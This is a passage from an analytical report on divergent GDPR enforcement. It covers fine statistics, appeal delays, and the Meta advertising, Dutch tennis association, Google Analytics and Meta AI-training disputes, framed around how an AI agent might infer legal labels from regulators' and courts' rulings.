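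Fines are also unusual. The campaign group noyb calculated from EDPB statistics that an average of 1.3 per cent of cases before the authorities end in a fine (*Data Protection Day*, 2025). An authority that prefers reprimands may find just as many breaches as one that prefers fines.

A Danish case shows that the size of a fine can be a poor measure of the breach. A district court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for breaking the GDPR's limits on data storage, based only on the company's own turnover. After asking the Court of Justice for guidance, a higher court used the turnover of the whole corporate group and raised the fine fifteenfold, to about €200,700, for the same breach.

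Counts of fines also differ by source. Authorities had reported more than 6,680 fines to the Commission by the time of its 2024 report, while the public tracker run by the law firm CMS (2026) had recorded 2,685 by March 2026. CMS notes that national law often determines what authorities publish. A model trained on public decisions would therefore learn more about the law in countries that publish more.

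Research that looks beyond the totals still covers enforcement and compliance more than how authorities interpret the law. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) found considerable differences in compliance rates between EU countries, and attributes them partly to inactive authorities and contradictory guidance from regulators. The contradictory guidance is direct evidence that regulators interpret the law differently. The compliance rates are weaker evidence, because a website may ignore a rule that every authority interprets the same way.

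The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, compared workplace cases and found that authorities differ in their procedures, investigation methods, sanctions and the priority they give to employment cases. Most of these differences would not change an agent's label. The foundation also cautions that limited and inconsistent data make enforcement hard to assess.

To measure how often authorities disagree about whether conduct breaks the law, researchers could give several of them the same file, ask each for a verdict without showing it the others' answers, and count how often the verdicts differ. This would hold the facts constant and separate findings of breach from choices about fines, which enforcement totals cannot do.

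### Time to a final ruling

Most complaints are closed within a year. The Commission reports that the median time from receiving a complaint to closing it ranges from one month in Denmark to twelve months in the slowest countries, with Ireland at three months. These figures include complaints that end in a settlement, so they do not show how long a decision takes.

Cases that companies fight in court take much longer. The six below are prominent examples, not a representative sample:

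| Case | Start | Authority's decision | Latest step | Final ruling on the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, advertising | Complaint, May 2018 | EDPB ruling, December 2022 | Court challenges pending in early 2026 | None after more than seven years |
| ILVA, data storage | 2018 | Authority proposed a fine | Higher court raised the fine, 2025 | Yes, after about seven years |
| WhatsApp, transparency | Inquiry, December 2018 | September 2021 | Returned to the General Court, February 2026 | None after seven years |
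| VRT, cookie banners | Complaint, August 2021 | None on the banners | EDPB ordered an examination, May 2026 | None after nearly five years |
| TikTok, transfers to China | Inquiry, September 2021 | April 2025 | Irish authority reconsidering its ban, June 2026 | None after nearly five years |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Italian ban, March 2023 | November 2024 | Court annulled the fine, March 2026 | None after three years |

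The Meta complaint dates from the first day the GDPR applied, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. In January 2025 the General Court ruled on a related dispute about whether the EDPB could order the Irish authority to investigate further, but Meta's own challenges continued.

According to the EDPB's list of court cases, companies have challenged seven of its first nine binding decisions on disputed drafts. As of the EDPB's 2025 annual report, six of those challenges were still pending, and the Court of Justice had just sent the seventh, WhatsApp's, back to the lower court. EU judges had therefore not yet decided in any of the seven cases whether the EDPB was right about the company's conduct.

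An agent can follow an authority's decision while an appeal continues, but the decision itself took 33 months in the WhatsApp case and about 43 in the TikTok case. An agent that took a disputed action ten times a day would have taken it roughly 10,000 times before the WhatsApp decision and 13,000 times before the TikTok one.

### The 40 per cent estimate

News reports in 2026 said that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, or nearly 40 per cent. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) attributes the estimate to Alliance Risk, which it describes as a cyber risk advisory firm, while CSO Online (2026) calls it an insurance brokerage.

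Alliance Risk took its total mainly from the CMS tracker and checked it against other databases. The total ranges from €6.8 billion to €7.2 billion depending on the date of the snapshot. DLA Piper had reached about €7.1 billion in January 2026, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The numerator consists of just six fines. Courts had annulled Amazon's €746 million fine and OpenAI's €15 million fine. Meta was appealing three fines, of €1.2 billion, €265 million and €91 million, and TikTok was contesting one of €530 million. In millions of euros:

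$$\frac{746+15+1200+265+91+530}{7100}\approx 0.40$$

The percentage is calculated correctly, but it is a share of money, not of enforcement actions. The six fines make up about 0.2 per cent of the 2,879 actions Alliance Risk counted. The list is also incomplete. For example, it leaves out WhatsApp's €225 million fine, although the company was still challenging the EDPB decision behind it.

Appeals are common among smaller cases in some countries. The Commission reported that companies and other organisations had challenged all 26 Romanian decisions that found a breach, and 23 per cent of Dutch ones. The success rate was highest in Belgium, at 39 per cent. Most challenges were on procedural grounds, so a court may uphold one without ruling on whether the conduct was lawful.

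Neither court that annulled a fine found the conduct lawful. The Luxembourg court confirmed Amazon's breaches and annulled the fine because of how the authority had decided to impose it, so the conduct is still forbidden. The Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine because it considered the Irish authority competent, and it did not rule on the alleged breaches. Amazon's fine accounts for 98 per cent of the annulled total in euros.

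## What happened when authorities judged the same business practice differently?

Three disputes about everyday online business show what a company, or an agent working for it, could rely on while authorities disagreed. Meta claimed that its contract with users allowed personalised advertising. A Dutch tennis association sold its members' details to sponsors. Websites across Europe counted visitors with a Google tool that sent data to the United States.

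### Meta's contract with its users

Until 2018 Facebook and Instagram relied on users' consent for behavioural advertising, which selects ads based on what people do online. Shortly before the GDPR began to apply, Meta rewrote its terms of service and made contract the legal basis for most of its processing. Users had to click "I accept" or lose access. Meta argued that the click created a contract for a personalised service that included the ads, so it had to process users' data to fulfil the contract.

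On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints for an Austrian Facebook user, a Belgian Instagram user and a WhatsApp user in Germany. The complainants said Meta was still relying on consent and was forcing people to give it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which led the cases, circulated its draft decision on Facebook in October 2021. According to its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, it found that Meta had failed to tell users clearly which processing rested on which legal basis. But it sided with Meta on the larger question, concluding that Meta did not have to ask for consent and that the GDPR did not, in principle, rule out contract as the legal basis.

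The General Court of the European Union later summarised that conclusion more cautiously in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). It said the draft found that the complainants had failed to show that Meta could *not* rely on contract. This difference matters to an agent because "nobody has shown that this is forbidden" is a weaker label than "allowed".

Ten of the 47 concerned authorities objected. They disputed what the contract was for, not what Meta did with the data. They thought its core was much narrower than a personalised service with ads, and that Meta could perform that core without behavioural advertising. The Irish authority answered that personalisation, including ads, was central to the bargain between Meta and its users.

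Both positions have some merit. Facebook's whole feed is personalised, and it would be odd to describe the service without mentioning this. But if the terms of service alone define the service, a company can make almost any processing "necessary" by writing it into the terms, and the necessity requirement then limits almost nothing.

On 5 December 2022 the EDPB ruled that Meta could not rely on contract for behavioural advertising. It rejected many of the other objections, upheld the Irish finding on transparency and added a breach of the fairness principle. The Data Protection Commission adopted its final decisions on 31 December, fining Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram and giving it three months to comply. Its draft decision on Facebook had proposed a fine of no more than €36 million. The contract ruling explains only part of the increase, because the EDPB had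 also demanded higher fines for the transparency breaches. WhatsApp received a separate fine of €5.5 million.

### The Irish authority takes the EDPB to court

The Irish authority carried out the reversal but refused another instruction from the EDPB. Several authorities had complained that its investigations were too narrow because it had not checked whether Meta used sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR protects such data more strictly. The EDPB told the Irish authority to investigate this and produce new draft decisions. The Irish authority called the order open-ended and speculative, and said the EDPB had no power to supervise independent national authorities in this way.

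The Irish Data Protection Commission sued in February 2023, asking the General Court to annul only the parts of the three EDPB decisions that ordered new investigations. It did not ask the court to restore its own view of whether Meta could rely on contract as a legal basis. The lawsuit therefore concerned the EDPB's power to order investigations and could not change the legal finding on Meta's advertising.

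The General Court dismissed the case on 29 January 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers dismissed* reports that the judges had "no doubt" that the EDPB held the power, and said that the EDPB uses it only where the lead authority's analysis has a clearly identified shortcoming. heise online's *EU court backs EU data protectors over Irish regulator* adds that the judges rejected the argument that only national courts could review the scope of an investigation. The ruling could still be appealed at the time.

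The case shows that developers may wait years for an answer. The EDPB leaves a question unanswered when the file contains too little to settle it, as it did in the 2021 WhatsApp decision. It can now order the lead authority to gather the missing information. But the order in this case dates from December 2022, and the judgment confirming it came more than two years later. When that judgment ended the dispute over who could demand an answer about sensitive data, no one had begun drafting one.

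### From contract to legitimate interests

The EDPB had rejected Meta's legal basis for the advertising but had not prohibited the advertising itself. In April 2023 Meta switched to legitimate interests, which reopened the question of whether the advertising was lawful, this time under a different provision of Article 6.

This time an answer came quickly, from a case that had begun in Germany. Facebook had challenged the German competition authority's 2019 order against merging user data without consent. A court in Düsseldorf had asked the Court of Justice whether a competition authority may apply the GDPR at all and whether any legal basis in Article 6 covered such processing. The Court decided the case on 4 July 2023, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023).

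The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can rely on contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to what the contract promises the user. Processing does not meet this test just because it is useful or mentioned in the terms. The Court doubted that personalised content met it, since a social network could offer an equivalent service without it. The Court accepted that advertising could be a legitimate interest, but said that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to process their data for personalised ads without their consent, so the users' interests prevail. It formally left the judges in Düsseldorf to apply these tests, but in substance it had ruled out both justifications.

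According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A national competition authority can find, in the context of the examination* (2023), the judgment also allows competition authorities to find a breach of the GDPR while examining whether a company has abused its market power. They must take account of any decision or investigation by the responsible data protection authority. If that authority or the Court has already ruled on the conduct, the competition authority cannot depart from the ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it is unsure, it must consult the data protection authority. This removes one source of contradictory verdicts, but only when a ruling already exists. Otherwise, a competition authority can be the first to judge the conduct under the GDPR, as the German one was.

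In March 2021 the French authority decided that the rail company SNCF Connect could lawfully require customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket, on the grounds that the company needed the title to perform the contract. An association called Mousse challenged the decision. In January 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same standard as in Meta's 2023 case, that the data must be indispensable to the contract, and said there must also be no workable, less intrusive alternative. The requirement failed this test because a railway can carry passengers and address them politely without knowing their titles. An agent that had learned the test from Meta's case could have predicted this result, and would have done better than one that copied the French authority's verdict.

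### Norway's ban

Meta continued to rely on legitimate interests after the Court's judgment. On 14 July 2023 the Norwegian authority used the urgency procedure to ban Meta from relying on either basis for behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram in Norway. The ban took effect in August and ran for three months, and the authority added a penalty of one million kroner for each day that Meta did not comply.

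Meta asked an Oslo court to stop the ban and lost. It also filed administrative complaints, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. Norway then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for final measures covering all thirty countries. On 27 October the EDPB instructed the Irish authority to impose a ban within two weeks (EDPB, *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising*, 2023). The Irish authority imposed the ban on 10 November (EDPB, *EDPB publishes urgent binding decision regarding Meta*, 2023).

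By then the authorities no longer disagreed about the law, only about how quickly to act and which corrective measure to use. Silicon UK's *Europe Expands Ban On Meta’s ‘Behavioural Ad’ Practices* quotes the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, pointing out that the Irish authority had itself found that Meta had not shown compliance with the 2022 orders. An agent that followed the Court's reading would have stopped the practice in July and avoided the ban.

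Meta challenged the urgent decision, and the General Court heard the case on 5 March 2026 (Newman, 2026, *Meta Platforms asks EU court to annul 'urgent' decision*). Its lawyers argued that the EDPB had rushed and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. Courthouse News' *Meta battles EU regulators over emergency order on targeted ads* reported that one of them, Hans-Georg Kamann, rejected the charge of five years' non-compliance as untrue "in terms of where the regulators stood". He said the company had changed its legal basis each time regulators and courts clarified the rules.

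Kamann's argument is reasonable for the years before December 2022, when the lead authority's considered view was that a contract could provide a legal basis, but it is much weaker for the summer of 2023. The EDPB's lawyer, Grégoire Ryelandt, replied that the decision did not prohibit personalised advertising and only required Meta to satisfy Article 6. Shortly after the decision, Meta began asking European users to accept personalised ads or pay for a version without them, which started a new dispute over whether such consent is freely given.

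Meta's challenge to the original Facebook ruling was also still pending in February 2026, according to *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions* (Healy and Hunt, 2026). Among other things, Meta alleges that the EDPB exceeded its powers. If Meta wins on that ground, the fine may be overturned, but the Court of Justice's reading of Article 6 will still apply.

### What an agent would have concluded, date by date

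Suppose a smaller social network had copied Meta's terms in 2018 and had told an agent to run its advertising in compliance with the GDPR. This is what the agent could have learned about the contract basis:

| Date | Event | Label for ads on the contract basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | noyb files its complaints | None |
| February 2019 | The German competition authority rules against Facebook | Forbidden in Germany, for data from outside the network |
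| October 2019 | The EDPB's guidelines reject contract as a general basis for behavioural ads | No verdict, but a warning |
| 2020 | Two Vienna courts accept Facebook's contract argument | Allowed in Austria |
| October 2021 | The Irish authority circulates its draft | No verdict, but encouragement |
| December 2022 | The EDPB reverses the draft | Forbidden, in a ruling about Meta |
| July 2023 | The Court of Justice interprets Article 6 | Forbidden for any comparable network |

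The Vienna judgments came from a lawsuit against Facebook by Max Schrems, the founder of noyb. They are the awkward entries because they were formal verdicts on the very argument at issue and turned out to be wrong. Austria's Supreme Court corrected them only in December 2025. The court held that personalised ads finance a social network but are not an essential part of it, according to JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025). For several years, an agent that served Austrian users and counted only Austrian civil court verdicts would have shown the ads, believing they were lawful.

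If the agent had trusted the lead authority most, it would have come to the same view in October 2021, once noyb had published the confidential draft. If it had given the most weight to the EDPB's guidelines, it would have asked for consent from 2019 and been right. Guidelines are not verdicts, but in this case they predicted the result better than two courts and the lead authority did, because the authorities that adopted them were the ones that would vote if the Irish draft ever reached the EDPB.

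Even the answer of December 2022 took a while to reach outsiders. The EDPB settled the matter on 5 December, but it published its reasoning on 12 January 2023, a date given on the page for the European Data Protection Board's *Binding Decision 3/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023). Anyone who then switched to legitimate interests, as Meta did, had no verdict on that basis until July. The label belongs to the processing together with its legal basis:

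$$S(\text{ads},\ \text{contract})=\text{forbidden}\ \not\Rightarrow\ S(\text{ads},\ \text{legitimate interests})=\text{forbidden}$$

A company with six legal bases to choose from can therefore lose the argument on one, switch to another, and continue the same conduct while the authorities prepare their next argument. An agent that obeys the letter of each ruling would do the same, unless its designer tells it to check whether the reasons for the last ruling also apply to the new basis. Many of them did apply here, because the objectors had argued in essence that users did not sign up for the ads, and users' reasonable expectations are also part of the test for legitimate interests.

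### A purely commercial interest

In the dispute over legitimate interests in the Netherlands, the strict authority was the one that turned out to be mistaken.

In November 2019 the Dutch authority published its interpretation of the first of the three conditions for this legal basis, which is that the company must pursue a legitimate interest. It held that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises and protects it, and that making money does not qualify. Under this reading, a company with a purely commercial purpose failed the first condition, so the authority did not need to ask whether the processing was necessary or how much it affected anyone.

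The following month the authority fined the Royal Dutch Lawn Tennis Association €525,000. In 2018 the association had sold members' details to a sporting goods seller, which mailed them offers, and to a lottery operator, which phoned them. The association said it wanted to offer its members discounts and make up for falling income from membership fees.

Other authorities took a broader view of the condition. The EDPB's predecessor, a working party of all the national authorities, had said in a 2014 opinion on the older data protection law that economic interests could be legitimate, and gave direct marketing as an example. The GDPR's preamble uses the same example. Under French guidance on customer files, legitimate interests can be a basis for postal advertising, so the bicycle shop in Lyon could go on to the other two conditions, while a shop in Utrecht could not. The European Commission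 wrote to the Dutch authority in March 2020 to criticise its reading.

None of this produced a formal dispute at the EDPB, because the cases were purely Dutch. The correction had to come through the courts, in two steps.

The first case concerned VoetbalTV, a company that filmed amateur football matches and put them online. The Dutch authority fined it €575,000 in July 2020 because it considered the company's interest purely commercial. A court in Utrecht annulled the fine that November and rejected the authority's reading of the condition. The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, upheld the annulment in July 2022, but on the ground that the authority had failed to weigh VoetbalTV's interests other than profit. It left open whether a commercial interest alone could be enough, and the authority did not change its position. An agent in the Netherlands therefore still faced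 a conflict between the lower court's reading and the authority's.

In the tennis case, an Amsterdam court asked the Court of Justice in September 2022 whether a legitimate interest has to appear in a law. The Court answered on 4 October 2024, in case C-621/22, that it does not, and that a commercial interest can qualify as long as it is not contrary to the law.

The Court rejected the Dutch reading, but this did not establish that the tennis association had acted lawfully. Turning to the other conditions, the Court observed that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their details passed on. That would have been less intrusive, which suggests that the transfer was not necessary. The Court also told the Amsterdam judges to consider whether members could have expected the association to give their details to a lottery company, and drew attention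 to the risk of gambling addiction.

The authority may well have been right that this transfer was forbidden, but its reasoning was wrong, and the reasoning matters more for a specification. An agent trained on the tennis decision and its explanation would have learned to refuse every use of data that served only to make money, including the bicycle shop's letter to its own customers, which is much milder than selling a membership list. If the agent had learned only that this transfer was forbidden, it would have needed no correction in 2024.

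### The complaints about Google Analytics

In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which companies could freely send personal data to participating firms in the United States. Companies could still use standard contract clauses, but they had to add safeguards if American surveillance law would otherwise defeat the clauses' protection. A month later noyb filed 101 complaints in all thirty countries against websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for measuring visits, or a Facebook login tool. noyb deliberately made the complaints alike, so they are the closest the GDPR record comes to several authorities judging the same case. The EDPB set up a task force to coordinate the authorities' responses.

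These are the best-known decisions on Google Analytics:

| Authority | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | December 2021 | Breach by a health website |
| France | February 2022 | Breach, with one month to comply |
| Italy | June 2022 | Breach and reprimand, with 90 days to comply |
| Sweden | June 2023 | Breach by four companies, two of them fined |

All four reasoned in much the same way. The tool sent Google each visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser details and a unique identifier stored in a cookie, which together were personal data. American agencies could demand this data from Google, and Google's encryption did not protect it from them because Google held the keys. In a further decision in April 2022, the Austrian authority rejected the argument that such a demand was too unlikely to matter, because it found no exception for low risk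 in the GDPR's rules on transfers.

Other complaints ended without a verdict. The Spanish authority closed the one about the website of the Royal Spanish Academy, which publishes the standard Spanish dictionary, after the academy had stopped using the tool. This is better read as a difference in priorities than as a disagreement with Austria, since an authority can reasonably decide that a breach which has ended isn't worth pursuing. The closure doesn't reliably indicate how the authority would have treated a website that still used the tool.

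The facts were similar but not identical. Google offered a setting that shortened IP addresses, but not every website had switched it on, and it did not always work. The Austrian complainant had been logged in to a Google account during the visit, which made it easier for Google to identify him. The four Swedish companies were all found in breach, but they had taken different precautions, and this affected their sanctions. The telecoms company Tele2 had to pay 12 million kronor and the online retailer CDON 300,000. The grocery chain Coop and the newspaper Dagens industri had done more to protect the data and received no fine.

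A court case about a European Commission website shows how fine the factual distinctions can get. In March 2022, a visitor named Bindl clicked "Sign in with Facebook", and his browser sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. The General Court found the transfer unlawful and awarded him €400, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of judgments for January 2025. The case fell under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which has similar rules on transfers.

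He lost on the other transfers he complained about, which involved an Amazon service that delivers the site's pages from whichever server is closest. He could not prove that his data had left Europe in March, and the judges held that a mere risk of access by American authorities is not a transfer. In June his data did reach American servers, but only because he had changed his settings so that he appeared to be in the United States. An agent managing that website would have needed to know where each request went and why. "The site uses an American provider" would have been too coarse a description of the circumstances $c$.

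On 10 July 2023, days after the Swedish decisions became public, the European Commission approved a new arrangement for transfers to American companies that join it. Once Google joined, a website could rely on the arrangement when the tool sent data to Google, although it still had to meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as having a legal basis. Nobody had shown that the four authorities were wrong about the earlier period. The law had changed, so the same code on the same page could break the transfer rules in June and comply with them in August.

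### Who was right, how long it took and who paid

| | Meta's contract | Dutch view of commercial interests | Google Analytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter side | The objecting authorities | The Dutch authority | The authorities that found a breach |
| Result | The stricter side was right | The stricter side was wrong | The four decisions agreed, then the law changed |
| Time to an answer | Five years from complaint to Court ruling | Almost five years from guidance to Court ruling | 16 months from complaints to first decision |

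The authorities reached their first answer fastest on Google Analytics, where they had a recent Court of Justice judgment to apply and a task force in which to discuss the issue. In the summer of 2022, an agent at a Swedish company would have had no Swedish decision to follow, but three decisions from other countries had reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. Those decisions were good evidence of what the Swedish authority would do. The other two disputes were about a more basic question, what "necessary" or "legitimate" means, which discussion among the authorities had not settled.

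The Irish and Dutch authorities' errors harmed different people. In Ireland the error harmed users, because Meta went on processing their data for advertising without a valid basis while the authority accepted its argument. The authority later fined Meta €390 million, though the fines could still be overturned if Meta wins its court challenge. The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025) reported that the authority also had to pay the EDPB's legal costs in the dispute over new investigations. In the Netherlands the error harmed companies that refrained from lawful marketing or paid lawyers to defend it. VoetbalTV won in court, but only two months after it went bankrupt in September 2020. How far the authority was to blame for the bankruptcy is disputable.

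In the Google Analytics cases, authorities held the website operators responsible, although Google had designed the tool and few operators could have changed how it worked. The Austrian authority dismissed the complaint against Google itself, reasoning that the transfer rules bind only the party that sends the data. An agent that installs such a tool for a small business is on the sending side. It could not protect data on Google's servers from American surveillance law, but it could choose a different tool.

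## What happened when the conduct was training or running an AI system?

A website operator who learns that an analytics tool breaks the transfer rules can stop the transfers by removing it. Training an AI model is harder to reverse. The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) explained in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that current technology cannot remove the influence of data a model has already learned from, so a user's objection protects only against future training. A late verdict can therefore change what the company does next, but not the model it has already trained.

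Since 2023, European authorities have intervened against OpenAI's ChatGPT, X's chatbot Grok, Meta's Llama models and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Several of the companies changed their conduct as a result. But by March 2026 authorities had issued only one final decision about the launch of a generative AI service, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and a court in Rome had just annulled it.

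### Does a trained model contain personal data?

A developer that trains a model on people's names, posts or photos is processing personal data and needs a legal basis. It is less clear whether the finished model, a very large file of numbers, contains personal data. If it does, anyone who stores the file or passes it on is also processing personal data, and people can ask for their data to be erased from it. If it doesn't, the GDPR covers the training and whatever users type in and get back, but not the file.

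In July 2024 the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) published a discussion paper arguing that large language models do not contain personal data. Its annual report for 2025, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), repeats the paper's comparison of the model to an engine and the AI system built around it to a vehicle. On this view, safeguards should apply to the system because the risks to people come mainly from it.

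The main evidence against this view comes from experiments in which researchers extracted training data from models. *AI hot mess*, a critical account by Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, lists results from GPT-2 in 2021 to GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude in 2025. The recovered material included nearly verbatim text and people's contact details. Pesch adds that models produce false statements about people, and that it is hard to tell an invented detail from a memorised one without full access to the training data. The engine comparison fits a model that stays behind its developer's filters better than one like Llama, which other people can download and build into their own systems.

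The Irish authority wanted a common European position before Meta started training, so in September 2024 it asked the EDPB for an Article 64 opinion on general questions. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December, thirteen weeks after it had the complete file, which is fast for GDPR enforcement. Meta had paused its plans in the meantime, so the opinion came before the training.

The opinion settled two points of principle. First, a developer does not always need consent to train a model on personal data, because it can rely on legitimate interests if it meets all three conditions. Second, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it, so consisting of numbers is not enough to make it anonymous. Authorities have to judge this model by model. The HmbBfDI, which helped to draft the opinion, accepts that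 the opinion has replaced the Hamburg paper.

The EDPB also considered models that a developer has trained unlawfully, and distinguished three situations:

- **The developer uses the model itself.** Authorities weigh the interests on both sides and take account of any measures that reduce the risk to people.
- **Another company uses it.** The same weighing applies, and that company must be able to show that it looked into whether the training was lawful.
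- **The developer makes the model anonymous before using it.** The GDPR then no longer applies to the model, provided it stays anonymous for as long as it is in use.

The duty to look into a model's training affects ordinary businesses like the bicycle shop in Lyon, which almost certainly runs its agent on someone else's model. The HmbBfDI thinks it is barely possible to prove that a large language model was trained lawfully, because nobody can fully document training data that come mostly from the open internet. The shop can easily meet one part of its duty, which is to check whether an authority or court has found the training unlawful. But authorities have made so few findings about AI training that the absence of one is only weak evidence that the developer complied.

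The Hamburg authority has applied the opinion to LLMoin, a language-model system for public administration. Its examination began with a pilot project in 2023 and ended in October 2025. The authority did not decide whether the developer of the underlying model had trained it lawfully. It concluded that, for internal use by a limited group of people, the filters and standing instructions around the model sufficiently limited the risk of someone extracting personal data. A blocklist allows the administration to act on requests for correction or deletion without altering the model. Authorities in other German states can use the results if their own administrations adopt LLMoin. An agent working in one of those administrations would have an unusually clear answer, but only for this system and this kind of use.

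### The Irish statement on Meta's training

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it wanted to train its language model on public posts, photos and comments by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It intended to rely on legitimate interests and to let users object. After noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries and the Irish authority raised concerns, Meta postponed the start planned for 26 June. HmbBfDI (2024) called the legal basis an open question. Meta revised its plans after Opinion 28/2024 and announced in April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May.

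Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) published its position on 21 May, six days before training was due to start. The *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the improvements Meta had made at the DPC's request and after feedback from other authorities, including clearer notices, an easier objection form, de-identification of the data and filters on the model's output. Meta also had to compile a report, due in October, on how well the safeguards worked.

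The authority wrote in its statement that it would "continue to assess compliance" and that parts of the GDPR's application to this technology remained complex. It did not declare the training lawful, but many readers took the statement as clearance. Agence Europe headlined its article *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that the authority had allowed Meta to proceed. According to heise online's *Data protection officer finds Meta's AI training with user data "unbelievable"*, the authority had confirmed that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

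The authority had presumably formed a view, since it raised concerns, saw Meta revise the plan and then let it go ahead, so their reading is understandable. But its decision not to intervene could reflect several views, including that the training was probably lawful, that it was too early to tell, or that a breach would be easier to prove later. An agent needs to know which view the authority held, and the authority gave no legal reasoning in its statement that would show this.

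The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) thought that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to use "historical" posts, those from before Meta announced its plans, because nobody who posted on Facebook in 2015 could have guessed that the post would train an AI model ten years later. It had believed that the Irish authority agreed, and it describes the Irish change of position, after what it calls a few minor concessions by Meta, as surprising.

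The Hamburg data protection authority had already sent Meta a hearing letter, the first step towards a temporary ban in Germany under the urgency procedure. The authority confirmed the letter on 22 May (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*). Meta had until 26 May to reply. A ban could have kept historical data out of the training for up to three months.

### The Cologne court's reasoning

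A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The judges heard both sides and the Hamburg authority on 22 May, the day after the Irish statement, and dismissed the application on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25). At the hearing, according to Pesch, the Hamburg authority also gave up its 2024 position that language models contain no personal data. Pesch's account relies on two people who attended, one from the plaintiff's side.

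The court found, on a summary review, that Meta met the three conditions for legitimate interests. Meta wanted to offer an AI assistant adapted to regional customs, and such a commercial interest is legitimate under the Court of Justice's ruling on the Dutch tennis association. The consumer organisation argued that Meta could instead use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI, but the judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. The Hamburg authority agreed about the interest and mostly about necessity, but had doubts about details such as credit card numbers and car number plates.

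The court and the Hamburg authority disagreed on the third condition, the balance between Meta's interest and the users'. The court accepted that people could not have expected this use of anything they posted before 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start. It still allowed the use of older posts because they were already public and open to search engines, and because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. The Hamburg authority considered it decisive that users could not have foreseen the training.

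| Data | Cologne court | Hamburg authority |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own posts since 26 June 2024 | Meta may use them, since users had to expect it | Same in principle, but users had to expect it only from about 27 May 2025 |
| Users' own older posts | Meta may use them, since users can object | Legitimate interests does not cover them |
| Sensitive data about other people | No prohibition until the person asks for removal | Doubts that a right to object is effective enough |

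Both sides were applying Opinion 28/2024. In it, the EDPB lists factors for judging people's expectations, such as whether the data were public, where they came from and what privacy settings were available. The EDPB does not say how much each factor counts, or whether a right to object can make up for a use nobody expected. Five months later, a court and an authority applied the same factors to the same posts and reached different results.

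The sensitive data raised a harder problem because Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a set of data as a whole and cannot separate the contents, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. One exception is for information that people have manifestly made public themselves. It covers what a user writes publicly about her own illness, but not what she writes about a friend's.

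To get around this, the Cologne court relied on a 2019 judgment about search engines, under which the prohibition applies to the operator only after the person concerned makes a request. The court reasoned that the same should hold for AI training when the developer is not looking for sensitive data. It added that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on large amounts of data, although EU legislators had said in the AI Act that they wanted Europe to take a leading role in trustworthy AI.

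The comparison with a search engine is weakest on deletion, where it matters most. A search engine can delete a link when someone complains, but the court acknowledged that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told the judges that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would fade. The court also conceded that the main proceedings might require a reference to the Court of Justice, which it could not make in an urgent case.

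An agent should treat the judgment as a provisional verdict. In urgent proceedings, German judges need only find a fact more likely than not. The court accepted on that standard that the objection form worked and, based on a screenshot, that an average user would find the form simple. According to heise online, Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, told a conference a few days later that he had needed about half an hour to find the button on Facebook. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a designer who tolerates only a one per cent chance of illegality. Such a designer could not rely on findings made to this standard.

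Pesch goes further and considers the judgment fundamentally flawed. In her view, the judges gave too much weight to informal statements by a Meta manager and to a one-page Irish press release from the night before. Her two sources said that the court had suggested delaying the training by two or three months, and that Meta refused. They also said the judges had seemed ready to rule against Meta on another point. The consumer organisation had argued that putting Facebook and Instagram data into one training set broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services. But the court held that the restriction applies only when a platform links data about the same person. If it had decided otherwise, the training would have been illegal even if it fully complied with the GDPR.

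### Hamburg's withdrawal

On 27 May Meta began training and the Hamburg authority abandoned its urgency procedure, in agreement with the other German authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The Hamburg authority said that the European authorities were going to evaluate Meta's approach together. It told journalists that "an isolated urgency procedure for Germany is not a suitable path" for resolving their differences, according to Leaders League's *Germany backs down as Meta moves forward with AI training* (2025).

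It had not changed its mind about the older posts. In its annual report, published in March 2026, it still says it did not share the Irish and Cologne assessments. It could probably have imposed a three-month ban, but it gave that up because it thought a single European position mattered more.

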